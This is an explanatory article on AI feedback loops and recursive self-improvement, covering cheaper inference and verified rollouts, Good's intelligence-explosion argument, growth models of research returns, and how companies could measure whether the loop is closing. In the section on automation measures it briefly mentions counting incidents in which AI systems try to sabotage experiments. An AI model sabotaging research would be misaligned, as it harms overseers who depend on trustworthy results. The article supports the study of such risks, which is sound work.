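# Feedback loops between inference compute, training cost and self-improvement in AI systems

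## The proposed loop, link by link

In AI development, a feedback loop is a process in which today's AI systems help produce the next ones. Developers already use models to write training examples and code, and they pay for new chips partly with what the models earn. People disagree about how much this speeds up progress. It may add a modest amount to progress that staff and money would have driven anyway, or each improvement may bring the next one sooner. The strongest version is called recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The loop described below starts with the falling cost of running a model.

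### Training a model and running it

A large AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed while the model is in use.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjust its weights until it predicts what comes next well. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

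Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. One complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout, and the checker is called a verifier.

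Inference means running the trained model. The model generates output one token at a time, and each token takes computation, so a long answer uses more compute than a short one, and a hundred answers use roughly a hundred times as much as one. Answering a customer's question uses inference compute, and so does generating each rollout in a reinforcement learning run. Training therefore now includes a good deal of inference, and cheaper inference makes that part of training cheaper too.

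A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps useful. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that longer inference, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

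### Once round

If a developer's model solves a hard programming problem once in 200 tries on average, and the attempts are independent, a developer who can afford 20 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one correct solution. If the cost of running the model then falls to a tenth, through better chips, more efficient serving software, or distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more expensive one), the same money buys 200 attempts and the chance rises to about 63%. The developer starts to get occasional correct answers to problems that were previously too expensive to solve.

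A model that is only occasionally right can get better results by making more attempts, provided there is a reliable way to identify the correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. OpenAI also tested a version of o1 with extra programming training under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when the system chose its submissions carefully and would have averaged 156 had it chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because the contest's grader identified the correct submissions.

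The next link makes the process a loop, because correct attempts can go back into training. In January 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog, that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was "to generate training data for the next model". Developers can remove the dead ends from a session that eventually reaches the right answer, then train a successor on the cleaned-up transcript so that it gets there more directly. The mechanism is clear enough, but Gwern's account was an outsider's reading of what OpenAI was doing, not a disclosure by the company.

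The whole loop depends on the verifier. If it passes wrong answers, training rewards them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks the available checks by reliability, with formal proof checkers near the top, and finds that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement are in areas where the checks are most reliable. It calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The survey also describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round increased informational change again.

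After training, the model solves the hard problem more often than once in 200 tries. It can be described equally well as a stronger model or as the old capability at a lower price, because what used to take hundreds of attempts now takes a handful. This closes the loop, which started with cheaper capability.

Distillation alone cannot directly advance the state of the art, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it needs a better teacher to begin with. In the proposed loop, though, the teacher can be the same model with more time and a verifier. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished inference that serves customers from inference that feeds training. He thought that rapid growth in inference during training might only revive the scaling of pretraining, or might become a form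 of recursive self-improvement through "iterated distillation and amplification". In that process, developers use extra inference to get better answers than the model would normally give, train the model to give them straight away, and repeat.

Gains can be lost at any link. A developer may pass the whole saving on to customers, or spend it on attempts at problems that have no verifier. The model may also learn to solve only the problems it practised on. The calculation above uses a success rate of one in 200, but if the rate is zero, cheaper attempts still produce nothing to train on.

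### Three ways for the gain to come back

The route described so far is the data route, in which a model's outputs help train its successor. It works best where answers are easy to check.

A model that writes good code and runs experiments also helps people find better training methods, and this can happen even if nobody ever trains on its output. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. They treat inference efficiency as a separate loop. If each chip can run more AI researchers, the same stock of chips supplies more research labour, some of which can go into making inference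 more efficient. They judge this inference loop to be weak at present, because AI agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find.

The work people still have to do themselves limits how fast the research route can go. Under Amdahl's law, when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up set the overall pace. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

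The third route is through revenue, which better models bring in and which buys chips for training, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues let the economic part of their model represent either a country's output or a single firm's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the effect is already occurring when it represents a firm's revenue. They also note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment. Funding for chips can therefore far exceed sales, or run out while the models are still improving.

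The three routes are hard to tell apart in practice. A cheaper coding model yields more rollouts for the same money, saves engineers time and attracts customers, all at the same time. Anyone who measures these effects separately and adds them up may count one improvement several times.

### Good's argument, and what does not follow from it

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected science to then advance far faster than it ever had, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but that this was unlikely.

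The better-known version appeared in 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

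The weak step is the one marked "unquestionably". That a machine can design a better machine says nothing about how much better, or how much work the following improvement will take. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about the growth rate one gets from reinvesting intelligence in making more of it, which at least puts the uncertainty in the right place. Cunningham and colleagues object that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short. They complain that writers run several different ideas together, and their definitions are worth keeping apart:

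- A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies have these, and AI has had them for a long time.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that speeds up even with no growth in compute, staff or other outside inputs.
- An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

Some invented numbers illustrate the differences between these. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the productivity of AI research, and that the first doubling took 12 months. If each further doubling requires three times as much research work as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months. Without the feedback they would have taken 36 and 108 months, but progress is still slowing down. If each doubling instead requires only one and a half times as much work as the last,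 the next two take nine months and just under seven, and the whole infinite series fits within four years, which is an explosion in the strict sense. No physical system could follow that course to the end. A likelier course is a spurt, in which the intervals shrink for a while, then lengthen again as the easy improvements or the chips run out. The spurt would count as self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, but not as an explosion.

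Even if AI research were fully automated, progress might make one large jump in speed and then slow down. An acceleration could also be confined to tasks that are easy to check, leaving most of the economy unchanged. As of September 2026, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

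### Chips and factories

The definition above counts compute as an outside input, but that depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If AI also designed the chips and built the factories, much of the growth in compute would be part of the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes types of explosion along these lines. It uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely than the strict definition, to mean AI progress that becomes very fast because AI is improving AI.

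| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About 12 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new designs into factories and printing the chips: many months | About 65% | About 6 powers of ten |
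| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Building factories: years | About 80% | About 5 powers of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column is in effective compute, meaning raw computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The probabilities are conditional on AI having already taken over the work in question, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, so they are more useful as a ranking than as measurements.

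Forethought expects the loops to start in the order of the table, with each adding to the ones before it. Software alone could produce a software intelligence explosion. Software and chip technology together could produce an "AI-technology" explosion, and all three loops together a "full-stack" one. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology, and about 90% with all three loops. The software loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, neither better software nor better chip designs is enough to accelerate AI progress, which starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more chip factories.

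## Growth models: when feedback speeds progress up and when it fades

Software progress could keep accelerating without more chips if better AI adds research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have studied these two opposing effects in other kinds of research, and most formal models of an AI explosion build on their models. The models can't show that progress will keep accelerating, because the result depends on the values chosen for their inputs, but they show which inputs matter.

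### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. (This version omits a constant that only sets the units.)

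The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, the speed less than doubles because some researchers duplicate work or wait for one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for human research, so a hundred times the effort increases the speed only about thirty times. It predicts a value closer to 1 for AI researchers, partly because every copy of a model is equally able, whereas a field that hires a million people has to accept less able candidates.

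The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, the growth rate halves each time. Agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have also been growing two- to threefold a year.

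### When AI does all the research

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the equation to the case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. AI labour (L) is compute multiplied by efficiency (A), because a model that needs half as much computation can run as twice as many copies. With compute fixed, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The λ in this exponent comes from the feedback, and β offsets it.

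The ratio of the two, r = λ/β, is the returns to research. Above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. At exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential, and below 1 it fades. The ratio also has a practical meaning: it is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead, but both versions cross 1 at the same point.)

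For example, take λ = 1 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast:

| r | First three doublings (months) | Total gain after two years | Total gain after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | About 8-fold | About 22-fold |
| 1.0 | 6, 6, 6 | 16-fold | 256-fold |
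| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | About 31-fold | About 240,000-fold |

After two years, the fastest case is only about four times ahead of the slowest. Measurements of software efficiency are rough, so an observer at that point might not be able to tell which case they were in, but two years later they would have no doubt. At r = 1.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 55 months, so it must stop describing reality before then.

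Ord thinks it may stop fairly early. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model usually has to be trained before it can help with research. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If it has a floor of, say, three months, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, so efficiency cannot become infinite by then. This rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but not acceleration. Efficiency could double in one three-month generation, quadruple in the next and grow sixteenfold in the one after, which would be faster than any exponential if the pattern continued.

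Ord also points out that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. The model describes a growing workforce of AI researchers who never get cleverer, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Since real developers could also make the researchers cleverer, Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Estimating r from past progress

One can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over the same years. This assumes that human and AI researchers face the same diminishing returns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r made this way in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

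| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

All but the last row come from Epoch AI. The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a given standard halved about every nine months, and Epoch compared this with the number of researchers in the field. The range around the estimate is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much cruder. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 4. Eth and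 Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

They then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Better ways of prompting and fine-tuning a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which the efficiency data largely miss, might double it again. That led them to a best guess of about 1 to 4. But all the data came from a period when the computing power available to researchers grew every year, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from the extra chips. They therefore cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for research on fixed hardware.

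That last step changes the estimate from "probably explosive" to "could go either way", and it has the least data behind it. Eth and Davidson give reasons why fixed hardware might matter less than it seems. Efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whether research labour can replace compute more generally is unsettled, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found opposite answers depending on how one counts the compute that experiments need. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses the most detailed earlier study of software returns and concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the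 evidence is not conclusive.

Later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI, with language models at the top. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. But the result is very sensitive to r. In the example with a first doubling of six months, a tenfold speed-up takes about 19 months at r = 1.9 and just over four years at r = 1.2.

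Progress could also be fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if automation first cut the doubling time to one month, r = 0.7 would still allow roughly a 30-fold improvement in a little under a year, even though progress would be slowing throughout. Even a high r would have to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no good reason why that limit should lie just above the level of human researchers.

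### A test for the loop as it is now

These estimates of r assume that AI has already taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues developed a condition that can be applied while people still do much of it. They describe each link in the loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed.

Higher algorithmic efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. The direct effect is already in the Jones model, where its elasticity is 1 − β. This is the self-feedback, and in most fields it is well below 1. The indirect effect runs through the core loop, from efficiency to capabilities to discovery, and its strength is the product of the two elasticities along the way. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

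self-feedback + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on discovery) > 1

The threshold is 1 because a 1% rise in efficiency must speed up discovery by more than 1% for the *proportional* growth rate to rise. Suppose the self-feedback is 0.2 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%. If each 1% gain in capabilities speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and progress slows unless staff or compute grows. If the speedup is 0.5% instead, the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates by itself. If AI does all the research at constant ability, the core loop contributes λ, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

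To put real numbers in, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors that must multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** They took both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have been growing about threefold a year, which makes this factor 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capabilities.** They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. Assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much, this factor is about 6.5 in the units they use.
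- **The effect of capabilities on research effort.** There is almost no direct evidence for this one, so they solved for the value it would need.

Acceleration sustains itself if one extra ECI point makes AI research and development at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

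For comparison, they estimated the average effect so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

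Even 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the effect, and engineers' labour is only one of the inputs to research. But an average over more than a year hides a rising trend. Early models gave researchers almost no help, and each recent point of capability has probably helped more than the one before. The calculation is therefore some evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but much weaker evidence that it won't do so later.

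The calibration also leaves out the inference and revenue loops. Both would add to the total, so either could push the system over the threshold if the core loop alone fell short. Cunningham and colleagues left out the revenue loop partly because it is slower.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single capability score also hides the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop depends only on AI getting better at finding algorithmic improvements, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability. The condition doesn't include the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy.

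An acceleration might stay within tasks that are easy to check. Improving an algorithm is often one of them, but much other useful work has vague goals or slow feedback. A feedback loop could therefore exist even while productivity figures stay flat, and rapid gains in programming scores don't prove that other work will speed up too. Progress could still spread if, for example, a narrow system searching for better training methods found one that lets models learn from very little data, which would help almost everywhere.

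A similar problem arises inside AI research. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total by 45%, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even if the process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Some processes also have a ceiling. If the low-level programs that run a model on its chips already use half of the chips' capacity, their efficiency can at most double. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in growth spurts, which end unless AI also starts to speed up the processes that limit overall progress.

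### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of inference compute on those tasks. Higher-quality work on a task that AI could already do counts as efficiency.

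Efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI gets cheaper at the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest. How much this limits research depends on how well extra work on one task can compensate for too little work on another. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, a laboratory with half its tasks automated could never do more than about six times as much research as its people could do alone, even with unlimited AI labour. With 90% automated, the limit would be about 370 times. If tasks could not compensate for one another at all, the limits would be two and ten times, as in Amdahl's law.

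If only capability improves, a shortage of AI workers limits progress. When a model learns to do more tasks, the same inference compute has to cover more work. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 4,000 cannot exceed the output of 5,000 researchers, however many tasks the AI can do. Efficiency gains add workers, as population growth does in ordinary growth models.

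Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each of two kinds of progress, and the smaller return determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli pooled four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year and compared it with growth of about 2.4-fold in laboratory staff. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold for acceleration.

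Tadepalli used time horizons to estimate the capability return because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones are automated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the longest horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. To convert longer horizons into automated work, he estimated how working hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths, and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

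To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

| Return | Central calculation | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, which in this model means an explosion. This figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he is clear that it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. There were no explosions in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress had one.

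Used alone, three of the four efficiency estimates would give returns between about 1.1 and 1.4, while the fourth would give about 0.1. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training, which amounted to a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. It may be the wrong measure, since it covers training efficiency and the growth model is based on inference efficiency. But if much of past progress came from methods that help only with ever larger training runs, efficiency would grow more slowly once compute stopped growing.

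The capability return is less certain than it appears. The distribution of working hours across task lengths comes from METR's test suite, and only 15 tasks in the sample took people longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the share of remaining work that each doubling automates from 60% to about 30%, and lowers the return to about 1.4. Assuming instead that tasks cannot compensate for one another at all also lowers the return to about 1.4, and making both changes lowers it to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so horizons measured on them may reflect narrow capabilities more than the whole of AI research.

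The model's largest omission is training and experiment compute, since it includes only inference compute. If testing new ideas takes larger and larger experiments, progress could stall for lack of chips to run them on, even with both returns comfortably above 1. On the other hand, the model may badly understate the effect of AI that chose research directions better than any person, because it would count such AI only as more efficient at that one task. And because the model always leaves some share of tasks to people, it gives little insight into what would happen if AI research became fully automatic.

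### Why the two calibrations differ

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration. In Tadepalli's central calculation, both conditions hold. The two results differ less than they appear to, because their basic returns to research are almost the same, at 1 and 1.07.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures and Tadepalli's condition differ in how much a gain in efficiency raises research effort. At 9% per ECI point, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a 1% gain in efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.6%, because people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition applies to where the process ends up if the trends continue, when AI does nearly all the tasks. If efficiency is the bottleneck then, a 1% gain raises research effort by about 1%. Both could be right, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong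 enough later, provided that growth in staff and compute keeps progress going in the meantime.

They could also be wrong for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues rely on what engineers believe about their own productivity. Tadepalli uses historical trends instead, but has to assume that those trends would hold if compute and staff stopped growing.

Both results are close enough to the threshold that a large error in the rate of efficiency progress could reverse them. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of making a model. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% per ECI point to about 7%, which is below the 9% they estimated. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of such growth. OpenAI reported in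 July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

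## What would have to be measured to show the loop closing

Developers agree that they use AI to build AI, but people disagree about how to interpret this. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the start of the feedback loop that Good predicted and others who see people using new tools for ordinary work. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observed that some writers apply the term to any feedback, which would include one engineer using a coding model.

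The stronger claim is that AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration. That takes evidence of four things:

| What has to be shown | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each link in the loop passes on a gain | Researchers improve one link, hold the others fixed, and get more out of the next link | The next link's output stays flat, or the developer spends the saving elsewhere |
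| The gain reaches the next model | A successor trained with the AI's contributions beats one trained without them on the same compute | The two successors perform alike, or the advantage vanishes in larger training runs |
| The next model contributes more than the last one | Over development cycles of equal length, each new model adds a larger percentage to research output than its predecessor did | Research output keeps rising, but each new model adds a smaller percentage |
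| The speed-up remains once other growth is taken out | Progress still gets faster after adjusting for growth in compute, staff and spending | Progress is no faster than that growth would predict |

Evidence for only the first two rows would show a working feedback loop, but that loop could still fade. Evidence for all four would show self-sustaining acceleration, though only for the period measured.

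### From more work to a better model

The effects of the links multiply, so a good result at one link is weak evidence about the whole loop. If a 10% improvement enters a chain of three links and each passes on half of what it receives, only 1.25% comes out at the end.

The most common mistake here is to measure research output by how much of the work AI does. Suppose that writing code takes up a quarter of a team's time and AI takes over all of it at no cost. The company can truthfully report that AI writes 100% of its code, but if nothing else changes, the team gets only a third more done.

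The volume of code is more informative than AI's share of it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he had to assume that code was as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Speed is also an imperfect measure of output. In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

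A gain in research may never reach the next model. Anthropic reports that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work, but this doesn't establish how much better the next Claude will be. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines "operational closure" as the fraction of the potential gain that gets through the whole development process. Closure is different from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where people check everything, if they evaluate good AI contributions quickly and put them into the next training run, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system if its results fail evaluation or nobody can run them safely.

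### Telling amplification from speed

Burtsev's framework separates progress that amplifies itself from progress that is fast for other reasons. It uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the operational closure, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability advances. If one of two identical laboratories gets a small head start by luck, its better AI makes its research more productive, but it has also used up some of the easier ideas. Its lead shrinks over successive models if R_AI is below 1, because the added difficulty outweighs the gain from better AI, and widens if R_AI is above 1. Burtsev notes that this is closely related to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

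The overall pace of research does not appear in the formula. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may progress much faster with the same R_AI, so a steep capability curve can't show that the loop is amplifying. Feedback can also matter a great deal without amplifying. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R_AI stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback brings the most advanced milestone forward from year 96 to year 74. (The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.)

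Conversely, the absence of an unusual speed-up does not show that the loop is weak. If R_AI is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a lead needs at least 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and chips the laboratory has, so someone with one year of data could easily miss the speed-up.

A total can also keep rising while its yearly percentage increase shrinks, so a rising total alone does not show that the loop is strengthening. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The yearly increase falls from 54% to 25%. These figures are opinions, and most technical work is not AI research.

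Adjusting for growth in compute, staff and spending can remove too little or too much. Counting only a company's own staff and chips removes too little, because some of the research behind its progress was done elsewhere. For example, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that language models commonly use residual connections, a network design that owes much to work in computer vision. Adjusting for chips that the company bought with its models' earnings removes too much, because it takes the revenue loop out of the result.

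Measuring one company at a time also misses the effect of improvements that spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each picks up gains from the other at a strength of 0.3. In Burtsev's network version of the model, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Progress across the two would therefore amplify itself, even though neither company's internal loop would do so alone.

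### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues drew up a list of figures that AI companies could measure and feasibly share. They consider three unknowns the most important.

One thing to measure is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies. Estimates of this growth for the whole process of making a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the compute used to train models since 2024 is uncertain. Publishing the compute figures would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues would also like efficiency measured in training runs of several sizes, since some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones.

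They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiment compute (used for trials that don't themselves produce a released model) and inference for research, because these shares are needed to calculate how fast total research effort is growing. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiment compute and 10% on inference, and these inputs grow twofold, threefold and tenfold a year. Weighted by spending, research effort grows threefold a year, but an outsider who didn't know about the inference would calculate 2.6-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, the return to research is 1.0 with inference included and 1.14 without it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the inference share.

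The remaining unknown is how much models contribute directly to research, for example the share of technical advances that AI produced. This is more relevant than the share of code AI wrote, but harder to count. If one person poses a question, a model finds the answer and another person notices that it matters, the company has to decide who gets the credit. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how well autonomous systems do on real training problems, and what a given sum buys when a company spends it on AI agents, people or both.

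More disclosure would help but wouldn't resolve every question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted had several plausible readings.

### Measures of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments or outside researchers could track. Four of them deal only with human oversight, such as counts of incidents in which AI systems try to sabotage experiments. These six bear most directly on the loop:

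| Measure | What it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | A faster fall suggests faster progress in methods or data | Larger training runs, which make some methods more efficient |
| Scores of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on the same research tasks | A win for AI-only teams suggests that AI could take over more research | The choice of tasks and the skill of the people |
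| Researchers' time, recorded by software | More time directing and reviewing AI suggests that AI does more of the work | A change in company priorities |
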